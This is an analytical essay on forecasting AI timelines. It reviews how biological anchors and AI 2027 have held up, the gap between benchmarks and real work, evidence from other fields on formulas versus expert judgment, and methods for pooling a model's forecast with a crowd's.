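There were good reasons to expect growth in time horizons to slow. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best AIs had passed this easier range by early 2025, yet the horizon then doubled faster than before.

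Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability clearly began to rise faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. It also warned that the speedup might not be general. Companies train these models by reinforcement learning, which works best in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Most of the benchmarks with long records come from those two fields.

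### What went wrong with biological anchors

The date biological anchors predicts depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. The most thorough check came in 2025, when John Crox published a report card on Davidson's 2023 model, which extended biological anchors by having AI speed up its own development. That model gave a median of 2043 instead of 2053. Astral Codex Ten applied most of Crox's findings to Cotra's original model as well.

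Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch's data for the early 2020s put the real growth at 10.7-fold. Suppose transformative AI needs a million million times the effective compute of GPT-3, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. The time it takes to close the gap is:

Years = 12 / log₁₀(yearly growth)

| | Physical computation | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to close the gap |
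|---|---|---|---|---|
| As Cotra and Davidson assumed | 2.8-fold a year | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| With only algorithms corrected | 2.8-fold | 3-fold | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| With Epoch's figures | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 10.7-fold | 12 |

(The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.)

Counting from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 with the assumed growth and about 2032 with the measured growth. Correcting only the assumption about algorithms accounts for nine of those ten years. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's full model and got 2030.

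The assumed growth of 3.6-fold a year is higher than the 2.1- to 2.5-fold that Cotra's long-run rates imply. The difference probably comes from spending, which she expected to grow unusually fast at first, from about $80 million for the largest training run in 2021 to $1 billion in 2025. Combined with her rates for chip prices and algorithms, that spending growth gives overall growth of 3- to 3.5-fold a year.

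Cotra had said she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source compared six programs that classified images between 2012 and 2019, and found that the computation they needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement in efficiency each year. She then assumed slower progress towards transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for something nobody has built. If she had used the 1.7 figure unadjusted, the gap would have taken 18 years to close. So her adjustment accounts for about four of the nine years, and the narrow evidence accounts for the other five. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and classifying images had become an easy task.

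The model's range of dates was also too narrow to allow for such an error. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, had pointed out that it used single numbers for growth in algorithms and chip prices. Giving each a range would have widened the spread of dates and might have shown how much the forecast depended on the least researched input.

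Since no AI has met Cotra's definition yet, this check covers only the model's inputs. The corrected date of 2030 could still be wrong if the computation required is far from her estimate, or if computation isn't enough. The crowd had no advantage on inputs, because the 2022 tournament's superforecasters were closer than Cotra on algorithms but so far off on spending that their inputs gave even slower growth than hers.

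### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a scenario based on both models and judgment, so its record isn't purely that of a model. But it includes dated numbers, published in April 2025, which make it easier to score than most long-range forecasts. Its authors measure its accuracy as a pace. At 65%, events that take 12 months in the scenario take about 18 in reality.

That was the overall result for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), but it depends on how the predictions are weighted. The group averaged them within categories first and got 58% to 66%. A simple mean of the 15 predictions is 75% and the median is 84%, but nearly half of the predictions (seven) are about computing power.

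The results varied a lot between categories:

- **Software benchmark:** The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company in the scenario.
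- **Time horizon:** Growth was at 104% of the pace in a central run of the authors' model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

The scenario and AI Digest's crowd can be compared most directly on SWE-bench Verified and revenue. Both overestimated the benchmark score, the scenario by 10 points for mid-2025 and the crowd by 7 points for the end of the year. The scenario was much closer on revenue, where it forecast more for one company than the crowd did for three combined. But the scenario's forecast was made a few months later, with newer sales figures.

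In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Part of the apparent improvement may come from the group no longer counting the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench. The scenario's political predictions had also begun to fail. It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that.

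Three months later, Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure they care about most, which is how much AI speeds up AI progress. The scenario was therefore closer on this point than the group's newer and more careful model, which had given such a speedup less than a 4% chance.

Outsiders are also least able to check this result. It rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times being unsurprising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI 2027* also had all of its predictions graded by its own team, although the team has published its spreadsheet.

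### Benchmarks and real work

Almost everything in this record concerns tests that a computer can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have made good predictions about the wrong thing. An extrapolation from Epoch's index gave the best AI an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about how their own staff use AI, Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon inside Google (about 9 minutes). When he instead used the models that each company's figures cover, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

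Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR has long warned that its tasks are cleaner than most real work and that its horizons are based on how long tasks take someone new to a project, who needs much longer than an experienced colleague. Some of the work that OpenAI's staff give to AI may also be impossible, and Anthropic's models may be ahead of those of the two companies Naam studied. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than either the extrapolation or *AI 2027* implied. A constant gap would only delay the forecast dates, but a widening one would make the benchmark trend a poor guide to them. Four months of data from one company can't show whether the gap is widening.

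METR's newest tests support the same conclusion. Its researchers asked AI models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgment that is hard to score automatically.

Revenue is the main evidence on the other side. Companies pay for AI because it helps with real work, however messy, and revenue has grown faster than even the optimists forecast. But revenue might grow that fast if AI did many short tasks cheaply, so it doesn't prove AI can handle long ones.

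### Does this tell us who is right about 2040?

The resolved forecasts provide less independent evidence than the tables suggest, because most of the outcomes depend on the general quality of AI models. Someone who correctly guessed that reasoning models would work well would have looked good on nearly every question for 2025. The record also favours people who expected fast progress. A question about when AI will first do something, such as the Olympiad and Riemann hypothesis questions, resolves as soon as AI does it, but a forecast of "not before 2040" can't be proved right until 2040. Questions with a fixed date, such as those about the survey's benchmarks, don't have this bias.

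The 2022 tournament directly tested whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their long-run views. The correlations between their accuracy and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most of the resolved questions weren't about AI, and the comparison used beliefs about risk rather than dates for AGI.

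In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at everything by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

A forecaster can expect high benchmark scores and still have a long timeline. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, who expects AGI decades later than Lifland does, largely because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of progress towards it. More data of the kind Naam used could settle that disagreement, but better benchmark scores can't.

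Short-run errors matter when a distant date depends on them. Cotra's median was late largely because she underestimated algorithmic progress, and correcting that estimate makes it about a decade earlier. A LEAP panellist who chose 2050 because the time horizon seemed to be growing slowly also has reason to choose an earlier date, but one who chose it because companies adopt new technology slowly has much less.

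The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times as much probability as the superforecasters, but if he doesn't, the superforecasters' 99% and the experts' 91% will be too close to show which group to trust about 2040.

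## What does research in other fields say about models against human judgment?

Too few AI forecasts have resolved to show whether models or crowds deserve more trust about 2040. Researchers in other fields have compared formulas with human judgment well over a hundred times, mostly on questions that resolve much sooner. The formulas have usually done at least as well, although people have an advantage when they know something important that the formula leaves out.

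### What energy technologies will cost

Forecasting a technology's cost is the closest parallel to forecasting AI progress, since both depend on research, investment and growing production. Cost forecasters mostly use two formulas. Wright's law, which comes from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, links cost to experience:

Cost = a × X^(−b)

X is the number of units that all manufacturers have produced so far, and a and b are constants that the forecaster estimates from past data. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by 20%. Moore's law links cost to the calendar instead:

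Cost = c × e^(−mt)

Here t is the number of years since the record began, c is the cost at the start, and m is the rate of decline. (Gordon Moore's original forecast was about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers now use the name for any steady exponential improvement.)

Moore's law and Wright's law give the same forecast as long as production grows at a steady rate. Moore's rate of cost decline, m, then equals Wright's exponent, b, times the growth rate of production (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*). For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 10.6% a year under either law. If production then slows to one doubling every four years, Wright's law gives a fall of only 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still gives 10.6%. AI forecasters face the same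 choice. Extending METR's time horizon by date is a version of Moore's law. The original AI Futures Model is like Wright's law because it ties the horizon to effective compute, so it forecasts later dates if growth in computing power slows.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to data up to a past year, then checked its forecasts against the actual later costs. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law came close because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A law combining the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

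Unlike those two tests, *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) included human forecasts. These came from expert elicitations, which are structured surveys of specialists. The model forecasts came from four statistical methods based on either deployment or time. The paper compared both sets of forecasts, which started at most ten years before 2019, with actual costs in 2019. It covered nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water.

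The statistical methods' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The statistical medians were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, an article from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. But every method underestimated progress on almost every technology. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector during those years in ways that the experts had not anticipated and the past data did not reflect.

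Forecasters of AI have made the same mistake, so it would be wrong to conclude from this study that the statistical forecast is the fastest plausible outcome and that actual progress will be slower. However, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, warns that the study covers only one period and a few related technologies, and that some of the experts' ranges included the right answer. The study doesn't conclude that models are better in most cases.

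The experts' overconfidence may be the more general lesson. When Meng and colleagues compared forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again usually narrower than the statistical ones. Experts' cost forecasts can also be far too high or far too low. Wind specialists surveyed in 2020 expected future costs about 50% below what a 2015 survey had predicted, as Beiter, Wiser and colleagues report in *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs*. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. They list shared information, herding and vested interests among the causes of biased expert opinion, but still recommend using experts alongside statistics.

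Elaborate models have done worse than the simple laws. Climate researchers rely on integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. Way et al. (2022) criticise these models' record in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*. According to a summary of that study, projections from the 2010s had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year, while the actual decline was around 15%. After ten years at those rates, the projected cost would be about four times too high. Some of these models also set a minimum cost, and real costs repeatedly fell below it.

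The energy record therefore supports extrapolating a measured trend, but not the broader claim that models beat people. Epoch's GATE, in which a planner invests across a whole simulated economy, is more like an integrated assessment model than like Wright's law.

Even a good trend can mislead if it combines parts that behave differently. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of wind and solar power into components. The costs of solar modules and their installation have both fallen by about 12% a year since 1990. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of building a wind farm haven't fallen, possibly because bigger turbines are harder to install. As turbines get cheaper, those other costs make up more of the total and slow its decline. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour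 in 2050 and never to fall much below $35, while solar reaches about $8. AI research could follow the same pattern if AI speeds up coding but experiments take as long as before.

### Psychologists and parole boards

Psychologists have argued about formulas and judgment since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person considers the facts of a case and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania, which are an example of the clinical method. Prison staff made a summary recommendation, and the case then went to an analyst and an interviewer. A statistical method would put facts such as the number of past convictions into an equation.

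Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical prediction with clinicians' judgment, and statistics did about as well or better in all but one. By the 1990s there were 136 comparisons, which Grove and Meehl reviewed in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Grove, Zald and colleagues calculated in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that statistical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In a later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl wrote that clinicians were more accurate in no more than 5%. Formulas therefore usually tied with clinicians or did modestly better, and they are also cheaper.

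Formulas can outperform experts partly because they apply the same weights every time. Suppose a formula has a typical error of 10 points. An expert uses the same facts and gives them the right weights on average, but the weights vary with mood, fatigue and the previous case. If this variation adds an unrelated error of 6 points, the expert's typical error is √(10² + 6²), or about 11.7 points.

The formula's weights don't need to be very accurate. Robyn Dawes showed in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979) that adding up the relevant facts with equal weights often beat expert judgment. Suppose three unrelated facts deserve weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A score that weights them equally still correlates at 0.94 with the ideal score, so it ranks people in nearly the same order. Most of the skill lies in choosing which facts to include and knowing whether each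 one raises or lowers the prediction.

Dawes's result gives little support to AI models whose parameters are educated guesses, such as Kwa's, because a wrong weight in a sum changes the answer only slightly, while an error in a growth rate compounds every year. Cotra included the right factors in her model and knew the direction of each, but one growth rate still made her date about a decade late.

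The evidence is stronger for asking experts about facts and using a formula to combine their answers. Energy researchers have asked experts how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit needs customising, then used past technologies with similar traits to estimate how fast its cost will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) reports that projections made this way for three technologies overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. Experts who forecast costs directly did poorly, especially for new technologies.

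### The broken leg

Meehl accepted that experts should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but a psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg, the psychologist should ignore the formula. The broken leg is certain, the formula doesn't include it, and it makes the outing very unlikely. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl*, Meehl argued that clinicians rarely have such clear information, so they can rarely justify overruling a valid formula.

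Overruling a formula takes more skill than it may seem. If a formula answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, a forecaster who reverses some of its answers improves accuracy only when more than half of those answers were wrong. That is more than two and a half times the formula's overall error rate of 20%.

People who reject AI trends often think they have found a broken leg. A law banning large training runs or a war that stopped the supply of advanced chips would be one. The LEAP panellists' doubts about whether language models can go much further are different, because similar doubts existed throughout the years in which the trend continued, though the panellists may turn out to be right. OpenAI's announcement of o3 was closer to a real broken leg for anyone answering AI Digest's survey at the time, since it showed that the survey's starting figures were already out of date.

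### Crowds and models in an epidemic

Most research on clinical prediction compares a formula with individuals, whereas AI forecasts usually come from groups. The COVID-19 pandemic provided a closer test, because crowds and models answered the same questions every week. From October 2020 to March 2021, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues asked researchers and volunteers to forecast weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead for *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022). Participants entered a full probability distribution on a website that showed past figures.

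Bosse and colleagues also ran two models of their own. One estimated how many people each infected person was infecting and assumed that this number would stay constant, so it roughly extended the latest exponential trend. The other predicted only deaths, using earlier cases, the usual delay between a case and a death, and the share of cases that were fatal. The benchmark was an ensemble that took the median forecast of about five models from other research groups.

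A forecast gets a lower, better score when its range is narrow and contains the actual outcome. The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, relative to the ensemble.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Ensemble of other groups' models | 1 | 1 |
| Model that extended the trend | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Model that predicted deaths from cases | Not used | 1.22 |

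The crowd was 11% better than the ensemble on cases and 26% worse on deaths. Case numbers depended on factors that were hard to model, such as new restrictions and changes in who could get a test. Deaths followed cases after a fairly regular delay, and a model could calculate the effect of that delay better than people could.

The difference was clearest at turning points. No forecast anticipated the end of the rise in German cases that November. The trend model overshot badly because it assumed that exponential growth would continue. The crowd adapted fastest, perhaps because its members knew that Germany had announced a partial lockdown on 2 November and tightened its testing rules on the 11th. This is an example of Meehl's exception, since people had a decisive fact that the model lacked. But the crowd recognised the turn only after it had happened. For deaths, the ensemble detected or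 even anticipated the December peak in Poland, while the crowd missed it.

The crowd was also overconfident about cases. Its 90% ranges contained the outcome only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead. The trend model made larger errors, but its ranges were more realistic because they widened quickly for later dates, while the crowd's barely widened. Meng and colleagues found the same overconfidence in energy experts.

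Only 32 people took part in this crowd, and a typical forecast pooled the answers of six. Most dropped out after one attempt, and the only two who forecast every week were study authors. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, a follow-up run in summer 2021, found that the crowd performed about as well as a European ensemble of models on both cases and deaths, though the result depended on details of the scoring. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that a small group of informed people can forecast a few weeks ahead about as well as several epidemiological models.

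### Adjusting a model, and trusting one

Companies that forecast sales often start with a computer's forecast and let a manager change it. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) studied more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies. The managers' changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies. Large changes tended to help most, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes helped much less often than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests managers were too optimistic about sales.

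The pattern makes sense if large changes usually reflect real information, such as a promotion missing from the computer's data, and small ones mostly don't. A change improves a forecast if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the error. If the computer forecasts 100 sales and the company makes 120, any revised forecast between 100 and 140 is an improvement. A manager who raises the forecast to 102 is right about the direction but only reduces the error from 20 to 18.

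AI forecasters such as Halstead and Lifland also adjust their models. Lifland's adjustment for scarce training data has a specific reason behind it, much like a manager's adjustment for a sales promotion. He also makes a general adjustment for unknown flaws, but the business evidence gives little reason to expect this to improve his median forecast. The possibility of such flaws is, however, a good reason to widen the forecast's range.

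People also tend to judge a formula's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people choose between earning money from an algorithm's forecasts and earning it from a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). People relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person. Professional forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The two findings are compatible, since people may trust an algorithm until they see it make an error. Experienced forecasters may also have too much confidence in their own judgment.

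Both effects could distort how readers compare AI forecasts. Everyone can see the mistake when modellers correct an equation they published, but the crowd didn't have to retract anything when Metaculus' date for weakly general AI moved by 25 years. A reader who trusts the crowd because modellers keep admitting errors may be penalising the modellers for making their reasoning public.

### Does the evidence carry over to AI progress?

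The record of AI progress is short. METR's time horizon goes back to 2019, which gives about seven years of data. Many of the cost records that Farmer and Lafond used were also short, often 15 to 20 years, so they worked out how the length of a record affects a forecast:

Expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a year's random departure from the trend, measured in logarithms, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The first term in the brackets comes from future random departures, which accumulate. The second comes from errors in estimating the trend's rate, and it grows with the square of τ. The table gives the typical error, which is the square root of the formula, as a multiple of K.

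| Years ahead | Seven-year record | 33-year record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 14 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 24 | 10.3 | 6.4 |

A short record hardly affects a forecast for next year, but it makes the typical error nearly 50% larger in a forecast for 2040, fourteen years from 2026. Two-thirds of the expected squared error in the 2040 forecast comes from not knowing the true rate. The choice of which years to use adds more uncertainty. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) found that the cost of launching satellites follows Wright's law, but that progress sped up around 2010, so its forecasts include scenarios based on growth over the last ten and the last thirty years. METR's record is too short for a thirty-year scenario.

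The formula also assumes that the causes of progress stay much the same. Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies included several whose trends clearly broke, and the simple method still gave reliable error ranges overall. Expecting an AI trend to break therefore requires a better reason than that trends sometimes do. There are good reasons in this case, since spending on chips can't keep multiplying at its recent rate for decades, and AI that automates research could make progress faster. A modeller can include both effects, as Kwa does, but the forecast then also depends on the chosen equations. In *The structure of technological learning* (2026), reasonable models of the cost of electrolysers, a young technology, gave materially different projections even with the same learning rate.

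People also have trouble forecasting events with new causes. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier research in which people beat computer models at forecasting two American flu seasons but did slightly worse on an outbreak of chikungunya, a disease that was almost unknown in the affected region.

Forecasters of AI benchmarks and revenue get feedback within a year or so, but nobody has yet been scored on a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Even regular feedback might not correct overconfidence. The COVID-19 forecasters could see reports of their past scores from late November, yet their ranges for case numbers were still far too narrow over the whole study. However, few of them stayed long enough to learn much from the reports.

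Forecasts of AI progress also go well beyond those in these studies, either in how far ahead they look or in how much change they predict. Meng and colleagues tested forecasts up to ten years ahead and Bosse and colleagues up to four weeks, whereas the Institute's median for AGI is 24 years away. The AI Futures Project looks fewer years ahead but predicts a very large change. METR's 80% time horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026, and Kokotajlo thinks an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one year of work (about 2,000 hours), which is 650 times longer. By comparison, solar modules took 57 years to become 2,330 times cheaper. Tests of cost forecasts over a decade therefore provide little evidence on whether a trend can continue through a change of several hundredfold in three to five years.

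The biggest difference between AI forecasting and these other fields is what people are trying to forecast. An energy forecaster predicts a price that anyone can look up later. Meehl's formulas came from past patients or prisoners whose outcomes were on record, but no company has yet built an Automated Coder, so there are no past cases to fit. Farmer and Lafond can estimate the chance that solar modules will undercut a competing technology by a given date because both have a price history. A modeller who extrapolates the time-horizon trend knows its starting point and roughly how fast it rises, but has to guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's guesses differed by a factor of 125.

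The energy research gives good reason to prefer the trend to the LEAP experts' forecast of 2030 for when AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon, because the target is a measurement and the trend has to be extended only a short way. It gives no comparable reason to prefer a model's date for AGI, because the level required for AGI is a human judgment.

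## How can a model and a crowd be combined into one forecast?

Forecasters can average the model's forecast with the crowd's, let people adjust the model's output, use the crowd's estimates as inputs to the model, or show people the model before they forecast. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* finds no consensus on how to combine forecasts, and lists the balance between people and quantitative models as a question for future research.

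### Averaging two probabilities

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the superforecasters' own forecast was 3.75%. These figures refer to somewhat different events, but they are far enough apart to show how much the choice of pooling rule can matter. The simplest rule is a linear average, where w is the weight on the first forecast:

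Pooled probability = w × p₁ + (1 − w) × p₂

With equal weights, the result is (35% + 3.75%) / 2, or 19%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds:

Pooled odds = o₁^w × o₂^(1 − w)

The odds here are 0.54 and 0.039. With equal weights, the pooled odds are the square root of their product, 0.145, which is a probability of 13%.

The rules differ most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%. If the superforecasters had said 0.01% instead of 3.75%, the linear average would have fallen only to 17.5%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.7%. Using the geometric mean therefore improves the combined forecast when a confident forecaster has good reasons, but can badly distort it when they don't. With the geometric mean, a single forecast of exactly zero makes the combined forecast zero. When the forecasts are closer, the choice of rule hardly matters. For AGI, combining the model's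 35% with the superforecasters' 13% gives 24% with the linear average and 22% with the geometric mean.

In its review of ten forecasts, Epoch AI used the linear average for models and the geometric mean for judgments. It averaged the models linearly because each starts from different assumptions. The overall chance of transformative AI is then the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model's assumptions hold. This calculation also assumes that one of the models is right, which is an optimistic assumption. People's all-things-considered forecasts aren't rival hypotheses in this sense, so Epoch pooled them with the geometric mean, which it considered best practice among forecasters.

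A model and a crowd don't quite fit either case. Treating the model as a hypothesis requires knowing the chance of transformative AI if the model is wrong, but the superforecasters' 3.75% already includes some chance that the model is right. This makes little difference here. A reader who gives the model an even chance of being right would get 19% if the 3.75% still applies when the model is wrong, and 17.5% if transformative AI is then impossible. So the linear average works well enough when the main doubt is whether to believe the model at all. The geometric mean suits two forecasts that already account for such doubts, like those from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

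### Epoch's weights

Eight people at Epoch set the weights for the 2023 review. They weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions were to be essentially accurate, and each judgment-based forecast by how likely they thought the forecaster was to be well calibrated. Among the five models, Cotra's biological anchors got an average weight of 0.50 and Davidson's semi-informative priors got 0.28. Among the five judgment-based forecasts, the Samotsvety team's got 0.40, Metaculus's got 0.23, and the survey of AI researchers got the least, 0.08.

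The averages hide large differences in the weights people chose. One person gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and another gave 0.14. Weights matter most when the forecasts disagree, which is also when people most want to combine them. If we apply each person's weights to the probabilities in Epoch's review, the models' pooled probability by 2050 ranges from 16% to 41%. For the judgments, all eight sets of weights give between 54% and 59%, because the judgments were already much closer together.

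Pooling also requires a full probability distribution from every source, but many sources publish only a few points. Holden Karnofsky gave probabilities for three dates, one of them only as "more than" 10% by 2036. A reader of Epoch's post noticed that the analysis treated this as exactly 10%. Epoch then fitted a curve to the other two points, which implies a 24% chance by 2030, a figure Karnofsky never stated. Epoch warns that the curve probably misses important parts of his view.

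### Averaging two dates

Averaging two forecasts' median dates can give a different answer from averaging their distributions. Suppose a model's probability for the arrival of an AI milestone is spread evenly from 2028 to 2036, and a crowd's is spread evenly from 2030 to 2070. Their medians are 2032 and 2050, which average to 2041. To average the distributions, we average the two probabilities of arrival by each year and find the year when that average reaches 50%, which is 2035.

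| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Crowd | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
| Average of the dates | 2035 | 2041 | 2047 |
| Average of the distributions | 2032 | 2035 | 2050 |

Averaging the distributions gives a median six years earlier and a much wider range. The median is early because the model assigns a 100% probability to arrival by 2036, which by itself brings the average to 50% by that year. The range is wide because the average leaves open whether the model or the crowd is right.

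Averaging the dates makes sense if both forecasts are imprecise measurements of the same thing. But much of the disagreement about AGI is over whether automated research will speed up progress as the models assume. Someone unsure about that should expect AGI either fairly soon or much later, and a narrow forecast centred on 2041 misrepresents this view. Averaging dates also fails when one forecast, such as Davidson's, has no median this century, though its probabilities can still be pooled with those of the other forecast.

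Organisers average forecasts in different ways. When Metaculus pools a team's forecasts of a number, it averages the distributions. Some epidemic forecasters instead average the values at matching quantiles, combining the lower quartiles with each other, the medians with each other, and so on. This is equivalent to averaging the dates in forecasts of when something will happen.

### How much weight should the model get?

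In *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969), Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two unbiased forecasts, meaning forecasts that are neither too high nor too low on average. If the model's typical error is m, the crowd's is c, and the errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

Weight on the model = (c² − ρmc) / (m² + c² − 2ρmc)

The crowd gets the rest of the weight. Suppose the crowd's date is typically wrong by 5 years and the model's by 10. If the errors are independent, the model's weight is 25/125, or 0.2. The table shows what happens as the errors become more correlated.

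| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Typical error with that weight | Typical error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 4.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 0.5 | 0 | 5.0 years | 6.6 years |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | 4.7 years | 7.1 years |

A model that is much less accurate than the crowd can still improve the combined forecast if it makes different mistakes. If the correlation between the model's errors and the crowd's is 0.5, the same model adds nothing. Above 0.5, the model's best weight is negative, which puts the combined forecast on the other side of the crowd's date from the model's. That would make sense if the crowd had relied too heavily on the model, but using a negative weight is too risky unless the correlation is known very well.

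### When the crowd has already read the model

Forecasters read the models, so their errors are likely to be correlated with the models' errors. Suppose a crowd using only its own information would typically be off by 5.8 years, and it also sees a model that is typically off by 10 years, with errors independent of the crowd's. If the crowd gives the model a weight of 0.25, as the formula recommends, its typical error falls to 5 years and has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's error. These numbers match the third row of the table, where the model's best weight is zero because the crowd's forecast already includes everything useful from the model. Averaging the two again would count the model twice.

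Such double counting can move the combined date a long way. If a model forecasts 2032 and the forecasters would choose 2060 from their own information alone, they might settle halfway between, at 2046. An equal average of the model and the crowd is then 2039, which gives the model three-quarters of the weight, although it appears to have half.

Epoch AI pooled the models into a median of 2089 and the judgments into a median of 2045, but never combined the two. It described the models as roughly "prior-forming" and the judgments as "posterior-forming". A prior is a belief held before considering a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the belief held afterwards. A good posterior already includes the prior, so averaging the two would be a mistake.

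The judgments also overlap. A commenter on Epoch's post argued that Metaculus and Samotsvety had already drawn on biological anchors, and that Cotra and Karnofsky had influenced each other through conversation. The commenter saw an "echo chamber effect" and gave much more weight to outside-view models such as Davidson's. Some shift toward independent forecasts is sensible, but an independent forecast helps only if it is also informative, and Davidson deliberately left out everything AI has learned to do.

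The amount of double counting varies between crowds. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament can't have relied much on anything like Cotra's model. If they had averaged different models' forecasts, weighting each by its chance of being right, their 3.75% chance of transformative AI would imply at most an 11% chance that a model with a 35% forecast was right. Double counting is a bigger concern when someone averages Metaculus' current date for general AI with the AI Futures Project's dates, since many Metaculus users probably read the project's posts.

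### Why equal weights are hard to beat

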